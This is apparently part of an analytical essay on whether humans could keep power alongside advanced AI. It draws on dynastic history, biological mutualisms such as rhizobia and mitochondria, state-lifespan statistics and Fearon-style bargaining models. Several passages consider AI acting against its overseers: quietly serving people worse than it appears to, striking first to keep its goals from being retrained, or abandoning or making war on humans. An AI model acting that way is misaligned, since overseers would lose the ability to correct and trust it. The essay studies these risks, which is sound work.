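Countries that expected to fall behind could stop supplying the leader, or threaten it with force. Qin's rivals had more than a century to organise and still failed, and an AI transition could leave much less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, while human decisions would not speed up to match. In its thought experiment, history runs ten times faster and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. A dozen governments would find it difficult to negotiate an alliance at that pace.

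Peaceful growth also gives other countries less reason to unite than an invasion would. Many of them would be getting richer through trade with the leader, and each would gain by keeping that trade while others took the risk of confronting it. Qin benefited from the same temptation to leave the risk to others when it asked Zhao for peace in 279 BC so that it could attack Chu safely. Zhao agreed, and Qin invaded Zhao 17 years later.

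A coalition that outgrows everyone else may not last either. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first coalition. Forethought answers that a shared ideology, binding commitments or a common government could hold the coalition together. The states that helped to crush Qi in 284 BC had none of these, and one of them, Qin, later conquered the others.

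A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the energy and materials in space. Other countries would therefore have to act before then, while the leader still needed something from them. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought suggests that America's democratic allies build more data centres and the most advanced chip factories, so that no single country controls everything AI needs. It also argues that sharing could suit the leader, since a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. This argument is persuasive while the leader might still lose, but a leader certain of winning would get nothing in return for giving up a fifth of the gain.

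## Mitochondria, insect bacteria and the breakdown of mutualism

Qin absorbed its rivals by conquest, but in biology one partner has sometimes absorbed another after living with it for millions of years. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food in human cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Chakraborty hopes that humans and AI can form a mutualism, a partnership that benefits both, but a partnership can survive while one partner loses almost everything it could once do for itself.

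### How soybeans penalise idle bacteria

Plants need nitrogen but can't use the nitrogen gas in the air. Soybeans, peas and other legumes rely on soil bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules, small lumps on the roots. The bacteria "fix" nitrogen, turning the gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise spend on reproducing. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why idle strains might spread. Plants pick up rhizobia from the soil instead of inheriting them, so a strain's future doesn't depend on any one plant's offspring. Several strains usually share a plant, so an idle strain can take carbon from the plant while the others supply the nitrogen.

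Legumes have two defences. Through partner choice, a plant forms more nodules with better strains. Through sanctions, it reduces its support for a poor nodule after the bacteria have moved in. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues, in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), tested sanctions by replacing the air around soybean roots with argon and oxygen, so that a normally helpful strain had no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules. The comparisons within one plant are the most informative, because the plant was still getting nitrogen from its other nodules. Preventing the bacteria from fixing nitrogen cut their reproductive success by about 50 per cent. The plants may have caused this drop by reducing the nodules' oxygen supply.

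West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, had already used models to argue against two other explanations of why rhizobia fix nitrogen for plants. One was that a healthier plant has more to give its bacteria, and the other was that it releases more food for the bacteria's relatives in the nearby soil.

The soybean experiment doesn't fully settle whether cheating benefits the bacteria, because bacteria in argon may still use energy trying to fix nitrogen, whereas a real cheat would save it. If that saving let a cheat reproduce 60 per cent more (an invented number), a sanction that halved its reproduction would leave it with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 times as many descendants as a working strain. Under that sanction, a cheat would leave more descendants than a working strain only if the saving more than doubled its reproduction.

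Sanctions seem to exist in other legumes too. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) simulated cheating in a relative of alfalfa and report that the plant responds by shutting down symbiotic functions and activating its defences. It is less clear how small a shortfall a plant can detect. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* notes that earlier work compared strains whose performance differed by about 50 per cent, so a strain that performed only slightly worse might go undetected.

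Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that both defences require leverage. People can choose and punish AI systems in similar ways today, since customers decide which models to use and developers can retire a model that performs badly. But a model that served people slightly worse than it appeared to might escape these defences, like the slightly idle strain.

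### How mutualisms end

In *Pathways to Mutualism Breakdown* (2006), the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms describe three ways a mutualism can end. One partner may become a parasite. Yucca moths, for example, normally pollinate the yucca plant and lay eggs in its flowers, but a few species descended from pollinators now lay their eggs without pollinating. A partner may also leave and live independently. Or the partnership may die out. Corals, for example, lose their algae when the sea gets too warm and may then starve.

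Theorists had written mostly about mutualists that turn into parasites. Sachs and Simms looked at evolutionary trees and found that this was relatively rare and that partners more often returned to independence. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) adds another possibility, that a species switches to a new partner.

*Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) identified about 25 separate cases in which seed plants had completely given up the soil fungi that help feed them. The change was stable only if the plants had other root partners or had evolved another way to get nutrients, such as trapping insects. This pattern is worrying for humans because an AI could likewise give up its human partners once robots or other AI systems could do what people did for it.

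Biologists disagree about how fragile mutualisms are. In 2011 Sachs and two colleagues used evolutionary trees to infer when bacterial lineages had changed their way of life, and concluded that mutualisms between bacteria and more complex organisms had begun and broken down many times. *Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* explains why bacteria picked up from the environment might be unreliable partners. They also have to survive outside the host, and adapting to life there can make them worse at helping it.

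Megan Frederickson, however, argued in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) that biologists had exaggerated the danger from cheats. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) supports her. It reviews many reports of poor partners but finds very little evidence that their behaviour gains them enough offspring to count as cheating. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* likewise finds that repeated exchange can sometimes keep a mutualism stable without sanctions, because a partner that gives less may not gain anything.

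These findings conflict less than they seem to. Seed plants have existed for more than 300 million years, so about 25 losses is a small number, even if the true number is several times higher. A mutualism can be very unlikely to fail in any given century and still have failed many times over that period.

Observers may also miss some breakdowns because of where they look. *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2020) describes a wild legume whose rhizobia have repeatedly stopped cooperating, although most of the strains sampled still help it. Researchers collected those strains near the plant's roots, so they could have missed any that had left and were thriving elsewhere in the soil.

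Most of the reassuring evidence comes from partners whose relative strength changes slowly. *From friend to foe and back* finds, in a mathematical model, that a stable mutualism can abruptly collapse into antagonism when cooperating gradually becomes more burdensome. If AI steadily became more capable, a long peaceful record would therefore give little warning of a collapse.

### How a partner becomes an organelle

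An organelle is a specialised structure inside a cell, such as a mitochondrion. Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Reproduction, symbiosis, and the eukaryotic cell*, treats the change from resident bacterium to mitochondrion as a series of transitions. Some bacteria that live in insects today have gone further through a similar process than others.

Some strains of Serratia symbiotica, which live in the guts of aphids, are at an early stage of becoming dependent on their hosts. *At the Gate of Mutualism* reports that they have begun to lose genes but can still grow in a laboratory and infect new hosts. Buchnera, another aphid bacterium, is much more dependent. It lives inside specialized aphid cells and makes amino acids that aphids need to build proteins but can't get enough of from plant sap. Mothers pass Buchnera to their offspring, and the two species have lived together for at least 150 million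 years.

Life inside a cell makes many of a bacterium's genes unnecessary, so mutations that destroy them do no immediate harm. Each young aphid also receives only a small sample of its mother's bacteria, which lets even harmful mutations spread by chance. Buchnera has no contact with other bacteria that could supply replacement genes. These losses have left it with a tiny genome, though mitochondrial genomes are even smaller.

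| Genome | Length in base pairs (DNA letters) | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|---|
| E. coli, a relative of Buchnera that can live without a host | 4.6 million | about 4,300 |
| Buchnera in the pea aphid | 641,000 | about 570 |
| Buchnera in the cedar aphid | 416,000 | about 360 |
| Mitochondrion of Reclinomonas, a single-celled organism | 69,000 | about 65 |
| Human mitochondrion | 16,569 | 13 |

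Mitochondria lost many genes in a different way. Pieces of their DNA occasionally ended up in the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. If a copied gene worked there, the mitochondrion could lose its own copy without harm. The cell now makes the protein outside the mitochondrion. A short sequence attached to the protein marks it for delivery, and import machinery carries it in. Human mitochondria contain over a thousand kinds of protein but make only 13 of them.

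By contrast, researchers have found no working Buchnera genes in the pea aphid's DNA. But aphids have acquired genes from other bacteria, and at least one of these makes a protein that ends up inside Buchnera. The aphid therefore supplies a little of what Buchnera needs to function, whereas a cell supplies nearly everything its mitochondria need.

By this stage the smaller partner cannot leave, though dependence is sometimes reversible earlier on. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes laboratory bacteria that needed each other's amino acids but survived stressful conditions by becoming self-sufficient again. A bacterium that has lost most of its genes has much less genetic material with which to regain its independence.

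The host is trapped too, because it relies on a partner that keeps deteriorating. In the cedar aphid, Buchnera can no longer make the amino acid tryptophan on its own, so a strain of Serratia symbiotica completes the process. A few aphids have lost Buchnera altogether and live with a yeast-like fungus or a different bacterium. Hosts also have a supply of possible replacements. *A Novel Human-Infection-Derived Bacterium Provides Insights into the Evolutionary Origins* (Clayton, Oakeson and colleagues, 2012) describes a bacterium from a human infection and concludes that its ancestral relatives independently gave rise to the partners of several insects.

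Some hosts can do without even mitochondria. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and her colleagues reported that they could find no trace of one in Monocercomonoides, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. It lives with little oxygen and gets its energy from reactions that don't need a mitochondrion. Similar organisms usually keep a shrunken mitochondrion because it helps to build clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. The ancestors of Monocercomonoides acquired bacterial genes for building these clusters another way. With this substitute, they could lose the mitochondrion after a partnership of more than a billion years.

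### Better off than what?

In *Endosymbiosis: The Feeling Is Not Mutual* (2017), Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argue that endosymbiosis is closer to exploitation by the host than to mutual benefit. For example, it is easier to see what an aphid gains from its Buchnera bacteria than what the bacteria gain. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter that cites their work, accepts that mitochondria and their host cells can't live without each other today, but adds that this doesn't mean the relationship began by benefiting both.

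Their argument also exposes a weakness in the usual definition of mutualism, which counts an organism as a mutualist if it is better off with its partner than without it. Buchnera meets this definition because it would die outside the aphid, but any partner that can no longer live alone also meets it, however badly the other treats it. People who had forgotten how to grow food without AI would likewise be better off with AI than without it, on almost any terms. Mohseni avoids this problem by comparing people's position with their position before AI.

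Biologists usually measure benefit by surviving descendants, which is a poor guide to welfare. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, so by this measure chickens have gained enormously from living with people. Yet farms commonly slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old. Mitochondria presumably have no welfare, so they can't show how it relates to reproductive success.

Domestication is perhaps a better comparison for humans and AI, because animals have welfare. Following the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, Mohseni describes it as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. The animals' numbers can still fall if people stop needing them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

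The number of American horses later rose again, partly because people enjoy riding them. Many pet dogs live comfortably without working because their owners are fond of them. A weaker partner can therefore survive and live well without being useful, if the stronger one cares about it. But the owner still decides whether the dog breeds, where it lives and when a vet puts it down. In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an AI has the same kind of power over humans.

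### Would humans be the host or the organelle?

In a 2025 essay in PNAS, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole, such as an animal made of many cells. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in people's growing dependence on AI and in its influence on their careers and choice of partners. In one possible future, humans would provide reproduction and energy, while AI handled information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) adds that people could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates.

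For natural selection to act on humans and AI together, the combination has to reproduce, and its offspring have to resemble it. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) gives an example in which every child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Families with more successful combinations would then pass on both their genes and their AI. He also imagines companies whose routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions are stored in an AI that someone can copy. Each copy could recruit new workers and start a similar company. Competition would favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and these might hire and keep people who did what the AI required.

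Rainey calls his analysis speculative. Selection among families would be very slow, since a human generation takes over 20 years, while developers release new AI models every few months. Selection among companies is more plausible because a firm could copy its AI in a day. But a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what more a combination of humans and AI would need to become a cognitive individual. Without those further features, people could be parts of a larger whole and still have their own wishes.

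Hochberg says the change need not be threatening, because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a change that makes the whole more complex and stable isn't necessarily good for its parts, since even a healthy body kills huge numbers of its own cells every day.

Rainey also doubts that creating AI would by itself put humans in charge of the combination. In the merger that produced the complex cell, an archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and a bacterium became the mitochondrion. He argues that control would go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information, so humans could end up regulated by the other part, as the mitochondrion is.

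Humans are clearly the host at present, because they supply the chips and electricity and decide which models to copy. But some of the steps that turned a bacterium into an organelle have rough counterparts in how people use AI. Losing a skill, as the Polish endoscopists may have begun to do, resembles losing a gene. If a company stores its working knowledge in an AI system and its staff then forget that knowledge, it has moved much as mitochondrial genes moved to the nucleus. Staff who need the AI's instructions for every task would then depend on them as mitochondria depend on imported proteins.

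Unlike a bacterium losing genes, people can notice that they are losing a skill and act to keep it. If hospitals stopped training radiologists, for example, a government could pay the hospitals to resume. People also keep knowledge in books and can teach it again. But they can lose a skill within one lifetime, so they could become dependent much faster than any bacterium did.

Comparing humans to mitochondria may even be optimistic, because nearly all complex cells still need their mitochondria, whereas a self-sufficient AI would be more like Monocercomonoides, which can live without them.

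One way to keep an AI cooperative might be to make its survival depend on people's. Buchnera passes from mother aphid to offspring, so it has little to gain by harming its host. But living only inside aphids has also left it unable to survive on its own. Rhizobia can live in the soil between hosts, so they remain more independent but also have more opportunity to stop helping. If humans and AI depended completely on each other, people might be safer from being abandoned but would be unable to leave if the terms became bad.

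The soybean is in a better position than either bacterium. If its rhizobia fail to supply nitrogen, it can take up nitrogen from fertilised soil, while the rhizobia in its nodules rely on it for food. People are in a similar position as long as they can manage without AI while AI still depends on them.

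## What the cases share and how typical they are

Most of the rulers, states and communities in the other cases began, like the soybean, with something their partner needed or feared, but most of them lost it. In this table, "weaker side" means the party in the position humans might have with AI, even if that party started out as the master, as the Ayyubid sultans did.

| Weaker side | Leverage at the start | How it lost this | Trigger | Time taken | End state | Later reversal |
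|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyubid sultans | Pay, land and promotion for their slave soldiers | The soldiers won a war in the months after the sultan died | The heir threatened the officers' posts | About 10 years | Rule by former slaves | Ottoman conquest in 1517, but no Ayyubid return |
| Merovingian kings | Land, offices and the royal title | Mayors made their post hereditary and rewarded their own followers | Pepin's family had beaten its rivals | About a century | A new dynasty | None |
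| Japanese emperors | The only source of legitimate office | Regents governed for child emperors | A child's accession in 858 | Generations | Figureheads | Brief revivals; restoration in name in 1868 |
| Korea | An army, diplomats and rival powers to turn to | Japan removed them through agreements signed under pressure | War in 1904; the appeal to The Hague in 1907 | Six and a half years | Annexation | 1945, after Japan lost a world war |
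| Morocco | The sultan's signature and mass support | It kept both | France deposed the sultan in 1953 | 44 years | Independence | Independence itself undid the protectorate |
| Roman Senate | The treasury, and soldiers who wanted to go home | Long wars made soldiers depend on their generals | Civil wars | About 160 years | Rule by emperors | None |
| Egyptians under emergency law | An expiry date on each emergency | The government judged the danger and arranged the renewals | War in 1967; an assassination in 1981 | 45 years | Lapse after a revolution | Emergency rule returned from 2017 to 2021 |
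| Lebanon's Christians | The presidency and most seats in parliament | Their share of the population shrank and the state lost control of armed groups | Palestinian guerrillas arrived | 32 years | Civil war, then equal seats | None |
| Turkish Cypriots | Vetoes and Turkey's guarantee | They left the government, or Greek Cypriots forced them out | A proposal to abolish the vetoes | 3 years | A divided island | None |
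| Qin's six rivals | Armies and a possible alliance | They fought each other and lost land piece by piece | The attack on Qi in 284 BC | About 135 years | A single empire | Several break-ups, but unity returned |
| Ancestors of mitochondria | The ability to live alone | Their genes decayed or moved to the nucleus | None known | Unknown | Organelles | None known |

In several of these cases, the weaker side lost the practical means to resist well before it lost its title. Korea lost its diplomats in 1905 and its army in 1907 but kept an emperor until 1910. The Frankish mayors controlled the army and much of the land for decades before Pepin took the crown. The Turkish Cypriots are an exception, because they lost their offices in a sudden break while they still had a powerful ally.

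Weaker sides that recovered their power usually depended on somebody else's strength. Other countries defeated Japan in 1945, samurai from Satsuma and Choshu fought for the emperor in 1868, and France needed its soldiers in Algeria when it left Morocco. No weaker side in the table recovered its power by appealing to its formal rights alone.

The table doesn't show that slow changes are safer than fast ones. Korea lost its independence within seven years and regained it 35 years later, whereas Qin's rivals declined for more than a century and never recovered. The table also has too few cases to rank servant arrangements, guardians and plural orders by how long they last. The durations themselves depend partly on the starting point chosen. The Merovingian decline took 111 years if it began with the death of Pepin I and 64 if it began when his family came to dominate the whole kingdom.

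### Why famous cases mislead

Most of these cases are famous because something broke down. Suppose, in an invented example, that 50 out of 1,000 arrangements fail, and that historians write about 40 of the failures and 38 of the survivors. A reader of their books would conclude that about half of all arrangements fail, when the true figure is one in twenty.

How the cases were selected also weakens the evidence about leverage. Even if the weaker side lost its leverage before most of the failures, it may also have lost it in many arrangements that survived. Korea, for example, was subordinate to Ming China for centuries and kept its own kings. Estimating how dangerous it is to lose leverage would require counting the arrangements that survived too.

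### How long constitutions, empires and states last

Large datasets avoid some of this problem because they include arrangements that nobody would choose for a story. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. They estimate that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19 per cent reach age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

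A new constitution doesn't always change how power is distributed. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2007, most of them under authoritarian governments, while Colombia changed its form of government several times under a single one. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. One reason is that an ambitious president can amend a flexible constitution instead of replacing it. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia pushed through amendments that let them run again, which removed a limit on their power but left the constitution in place.

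Empires last longer. Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires roughly followed an exponential distribution, with a mean of about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in 168 empires from the past five thousand years, with a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. In an exponential distribution, an empire's risk of collapse doesn't depend on its age. With a mean of 298 years, that risk is about 0.34 per cent a year.

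In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found instead that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or exploitative institutions might make older states less resilient. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

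Missing records could produce much the same curve. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that one of the two databases mostly sampled history once a century, so a state that rose and fell between 1110 and 1180 could easily be missing from it. His model, which assumed that states faced a constant risk of ending and that short-lived ones were unlikely to be recorded, fitted one database about as well as Scheffer's did and the other slightly less well. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing effect.

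These studies also count different things as an end. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which describes one of Scheffer's two databases, includes anything from total collapse to a change of ruling family. By that standard, the coup of 1250 ended a state in Egypt, even though most peasants stayed in the same villages and kept paying taxes.

Constitutions, unlike empires, seem to become somewhat safer with age. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009), an extract from the later book, gives a yearly risk that peaks at 27 per 1,000 at age 15 and falls to 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These levels look too low, since even at a constant 27 per 1,000, half of constitutions would last 25 years, when in fact only half last 19. The decline is more believable, because the 2007 paper also reports one. But it could occur without any constitution growing stronger, because fragile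 ones fail early and leave a larger share of sturdy ones. A long quiet record is therefore some evidence that an arrangement was well made, but only weak evidence that time has made it safer.

### What changed inside Venice and Switzerland

Venice is one of the five longest-lived states in Ciliberti's data, at just over a thousand years. It had a ruler called the doge until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797, but real power changed hands at least twice. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, trace both changes to long-distance trade. In 1032, newly rich merchants stopped the doges from passing the office to family members, and in 1172 merchants established a parliament. From 1297, a small group of especially wealthy merchants made seats in parliament hereditary and shut out competitors. Puga and Trefler describe the next three centuries as a time of oligarchy,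 monopoly and social stratification.

Venice had one system of offices for a millennium, but who held power changed enough in that time to count as at least three arrangements. The closed oligarchy was probably the most durable of these, lasting 500 years from 1297 to the end of the republic.

The Swiss Confederation, which traces its legendary foundation to 1291, comes closer to a plural order that restores itself. French troops occupied it in 1798 and backed a centralised republic. Swissinfo reports that the republic proved unworkable, and in 1803 Napoleon restored much of the old system of self-governing cantons. After a brief civil war in 1847, the cantons formed a federal state. According to the Swiss Federal Archives' *The Swiss state and its citizens after 1848*, the winners treated its constitution as binding on all the cantons, including the defeated Catholic ones, which at first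 tried to resist.

The members of the old Swiss Confederation shared power with each other but not with the territories they ruled. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, Vaud and Aargau became free only when the old order was collapsing in 1798. An order can keep power balanced among its members for centuries while giving outsiders none, and humans could end up as the outsiders in an order made up of rival AI systems.

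Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process". Reinvention helps the weaker side only if that side still has enough leverage to influence the new terms.

### From a yearly risk to a thousand years

If an arrangement has the same chance h of breaking down every year, its chance of lasting t years is

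(1 − h)^t.

| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 300 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (half gone in 19 years, like constitutions) | 2.6% | 0.002% | Almost none |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.34% (Ciliberti's empires) | 71% | 36% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A government focused on the next election would hardly worry about a risk of 1 per cent a year, but at that rate only about one arrangement in twenty would last 300 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, an arrangement would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, a fifth of the risk for the empires Ciliberti studied.

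Breakdown matters less if people can recover from it. Suppose humans lose control with probability a each year and regain it with probability b. In the long run, they are in control for a share of the time equal to

b / (a + b).

If humans have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control each year, and a 1 per cent chance of regaining it each year after that, they are in control 91 per cent of the time in the long run. If they can never regain it, that share falls to zero. With the same 0.1 per cent yearly chance of loss, 37 per cent of such worlds would still be under human control after 1,000 years and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. In general, if a state can be entered but not left, all cases eventually end up there, and a lower yearly chance of entering it only delays this.

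This conclusion assumes that the yearly risk doesn't keep falling. If it started at 0.1 per cent and steadily halved every century, the total risk over unlimited time would be about 13 per cent. A good arrangement could also be impossible to leave. If each year brought a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent loss and a 0.3 per cent chance of permanently settling on terms that suited people, three-quarters of cases would end on the good terms.

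None of the human cases shows what a permanent loss of control would be like. The mamluks fell to the Ottomans and Japan lost Korea because both had enemies they did not control. An AI with no rivals left that could keep its goals for millions of years might never face such a defeat.

### How AI differs from human servants and partners

Developers can copy an AI system and put the copies through thousands of staged crises, whereas a sultan could not find out before he died how his guards would treat his heir. But copies share their faults. If three independent guardians each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all three failing that year would be one in a million. If they were copies with the same flaw, it could be as high as one in a hundred.

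Retraining lets developers correct a system that has picked up the wrong goals, whereas Turanshah could not give his father's officers new loyalties. It also lets anyone who captures the training process redirect every copy at once. And because humans can't easily make a credible promise not to change an AI's goals later, an AI that cared about its present goals might have a motive to act first, as the officers did.

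Developers can record everything an AI system writes and study its internal computations, which should make betrayal harder. Merovingian kings could not inspect their mayors' thoughts. This advantage lasts only as long as people, or tools they have good reason to trust, can understand the records and computations.

Developers shape an AI's goals, so they can try to leave out ambition, jealousy and the wish to enrich one's children. Human servants have these motives, but they also share feelings and needs with their masters, and even a brutal mamluk needed food and air. If training goes wrong, an AI could have goals that leave no place for people, a worse starting point than any human minister's.

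AI could exceed its masters without limit, which would mostly worsen humans' prospects. The mamluks were no more intelligent than the Ayyubids, and Japan's lead over Korea was one that another country could match. If AI keeps improving, people's leverage may keep shrinking, and assuming a constant yearly risk would then be too optimistic. But the officers killed Turanshah because they feared him, and an AI that had nothing to fear from people would lack that reason to harm them.

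A ruler's death is a dangerous moment, as the coup of 1250 and the child kings of Francia and Japan show. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. At that rate, an arrangement would go through about 20 successions in 300 years. An AI that needed no successor would avoid these successions, but if it were bad, people could not wait for it to die. For now, developers release new models every few months, so AI systems are replaced far more often than the rulers of any dynasty were. Each replacement could correct a mistake in the old model's goals or introduce a new one.

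## Whether humans and a superintelligence could keep sharing power

In most of the historical cases, the weaker side lost its leverage before it lost its position, but history can't show whether a better bargain would have saved it. Political scientists study that question using models in which two sides either divide a prize or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of the prize, so there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. Political scientists try to explain why the two sides sometimes fail to agree on one.

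### Why a declining side might attack

One answer is the commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon modelled in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans and an AI have a prize of 1 to divide in this decade and another prize of 1 in the next. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes. Fighting costs the humans 0.1 and they would win with probability 0.7, so war now is worth

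0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

to them. If they keep the peace, the AI grows stronger, and by the next decade the humans' chance of winning has fallen to 0.2. They would then accept as little as 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to avoid a war, and the AI has no reason to offer more. Even if it gave them the whole of the first prize, peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so they do better by attacking now. If their chance falls only to 0.5, the AI has to leave them 0.4 of the second prize. Peace can then be worth 1.4, and a deal is possible.

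In the first case, both sides would be better off than in a war if the humans got the first prize and 0.35 of the second. But once the AI was strong, it would gain by breaking this agreement, and the humans would know this in advance. The humans' weakness alone doesn't cause the problem, because if their chance of winning had been 0.2 from the beginning, war would be worth only 0.3 to them, and the AI could easily offer more.

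In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. Neither side misjudges the other's strength or changes its goals. The officers who killed Turanshah were in much the same position as the declining side. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

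The figure of 1.1 depends on the stronger side setting the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for war that applies whoever sets them. War follows if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what both sides could secure by fighting. If war also costs the AI 0.1, it could secure 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the second prize by fighting. Humans could therefore get at most 0.3 by bargaining, which would make peace worth 1.3, the same as war. If humans' chance of winning fell to 0.1, they could get at most 0.2, and they would attack however well they bargained.

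An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to strike first. Powell adds that peace may fail because it is expensive to maintain. If humans had to spend heavily every year to deter an AI, they might prefer to try once to remove the threat permanently.

When power shifts slowly, the weaker side can lose much of what it had without a war. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the side that receives it stronger. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the two sides never fight. The rising side keeps making demands that its opponent is just willing to accept, much as Korea signed away its government in stages. Bargaining breaks down if a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a large jump in power. In Powell's version of the model, if war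 would destroy a fifth of the prize, it becomes certain only if the concession would raise the rising side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

### War between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which considers AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's and whose power is about equal to it. He expects large, sudden shifts in power, because AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities abruptly, and increasingly helps build its successors.

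The two sides might also disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. People who assume AI will always be docile might see no need to bargain.

A war between humans and AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at an obvious line, such as a coast or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to protect. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own that humans could agree to spare in return, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

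Some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power a limited amount. But in Fearon's model of gradual concessions, limited shifts are the ones that don't lead to war. Allowing small improvements, with an inspection after each, could keep the peace, though humans might still end up with very little.

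Goldstein's proposals include capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better, keeping civilian and military AI separate, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The territory would give them something to lose in a war, but if it had its own power stations and factories, it would also help them do without humans.

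He deliberately leaves out AI systems far stronger than people. He argues that models of war explain little about them, just as they explain little about people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. His analysis covers the period before superintelligence. What a superintelligence would leave people in a peaceful settlement is a separate question.

### What a peaceful bargain guarantees

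Mohseni compares how well off people were before AI (the pre-AI baseline) with how well off they would be if bargaining with the AI failed (the disagreement point). A bargain guarantees people only the disagreement point, which could be much lower than the baseline because an AI already in the world could take land, energy and materials from them.

Suppose people's welfare was 0.63 before AI and would fall by half without an agreement. They would then accept any offer above about 0.32. An agreement at 0.4 would be peaceful and acceptable to both sides, but it would leave people worse off than if they had never built the AI.

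In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The main quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help |
| κ | The AI's capability: how far each unit of resources advances its goal |
| α | The AI's alignment: the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |
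| γ | The loss humans can inflict on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |
| x_h | The share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI |

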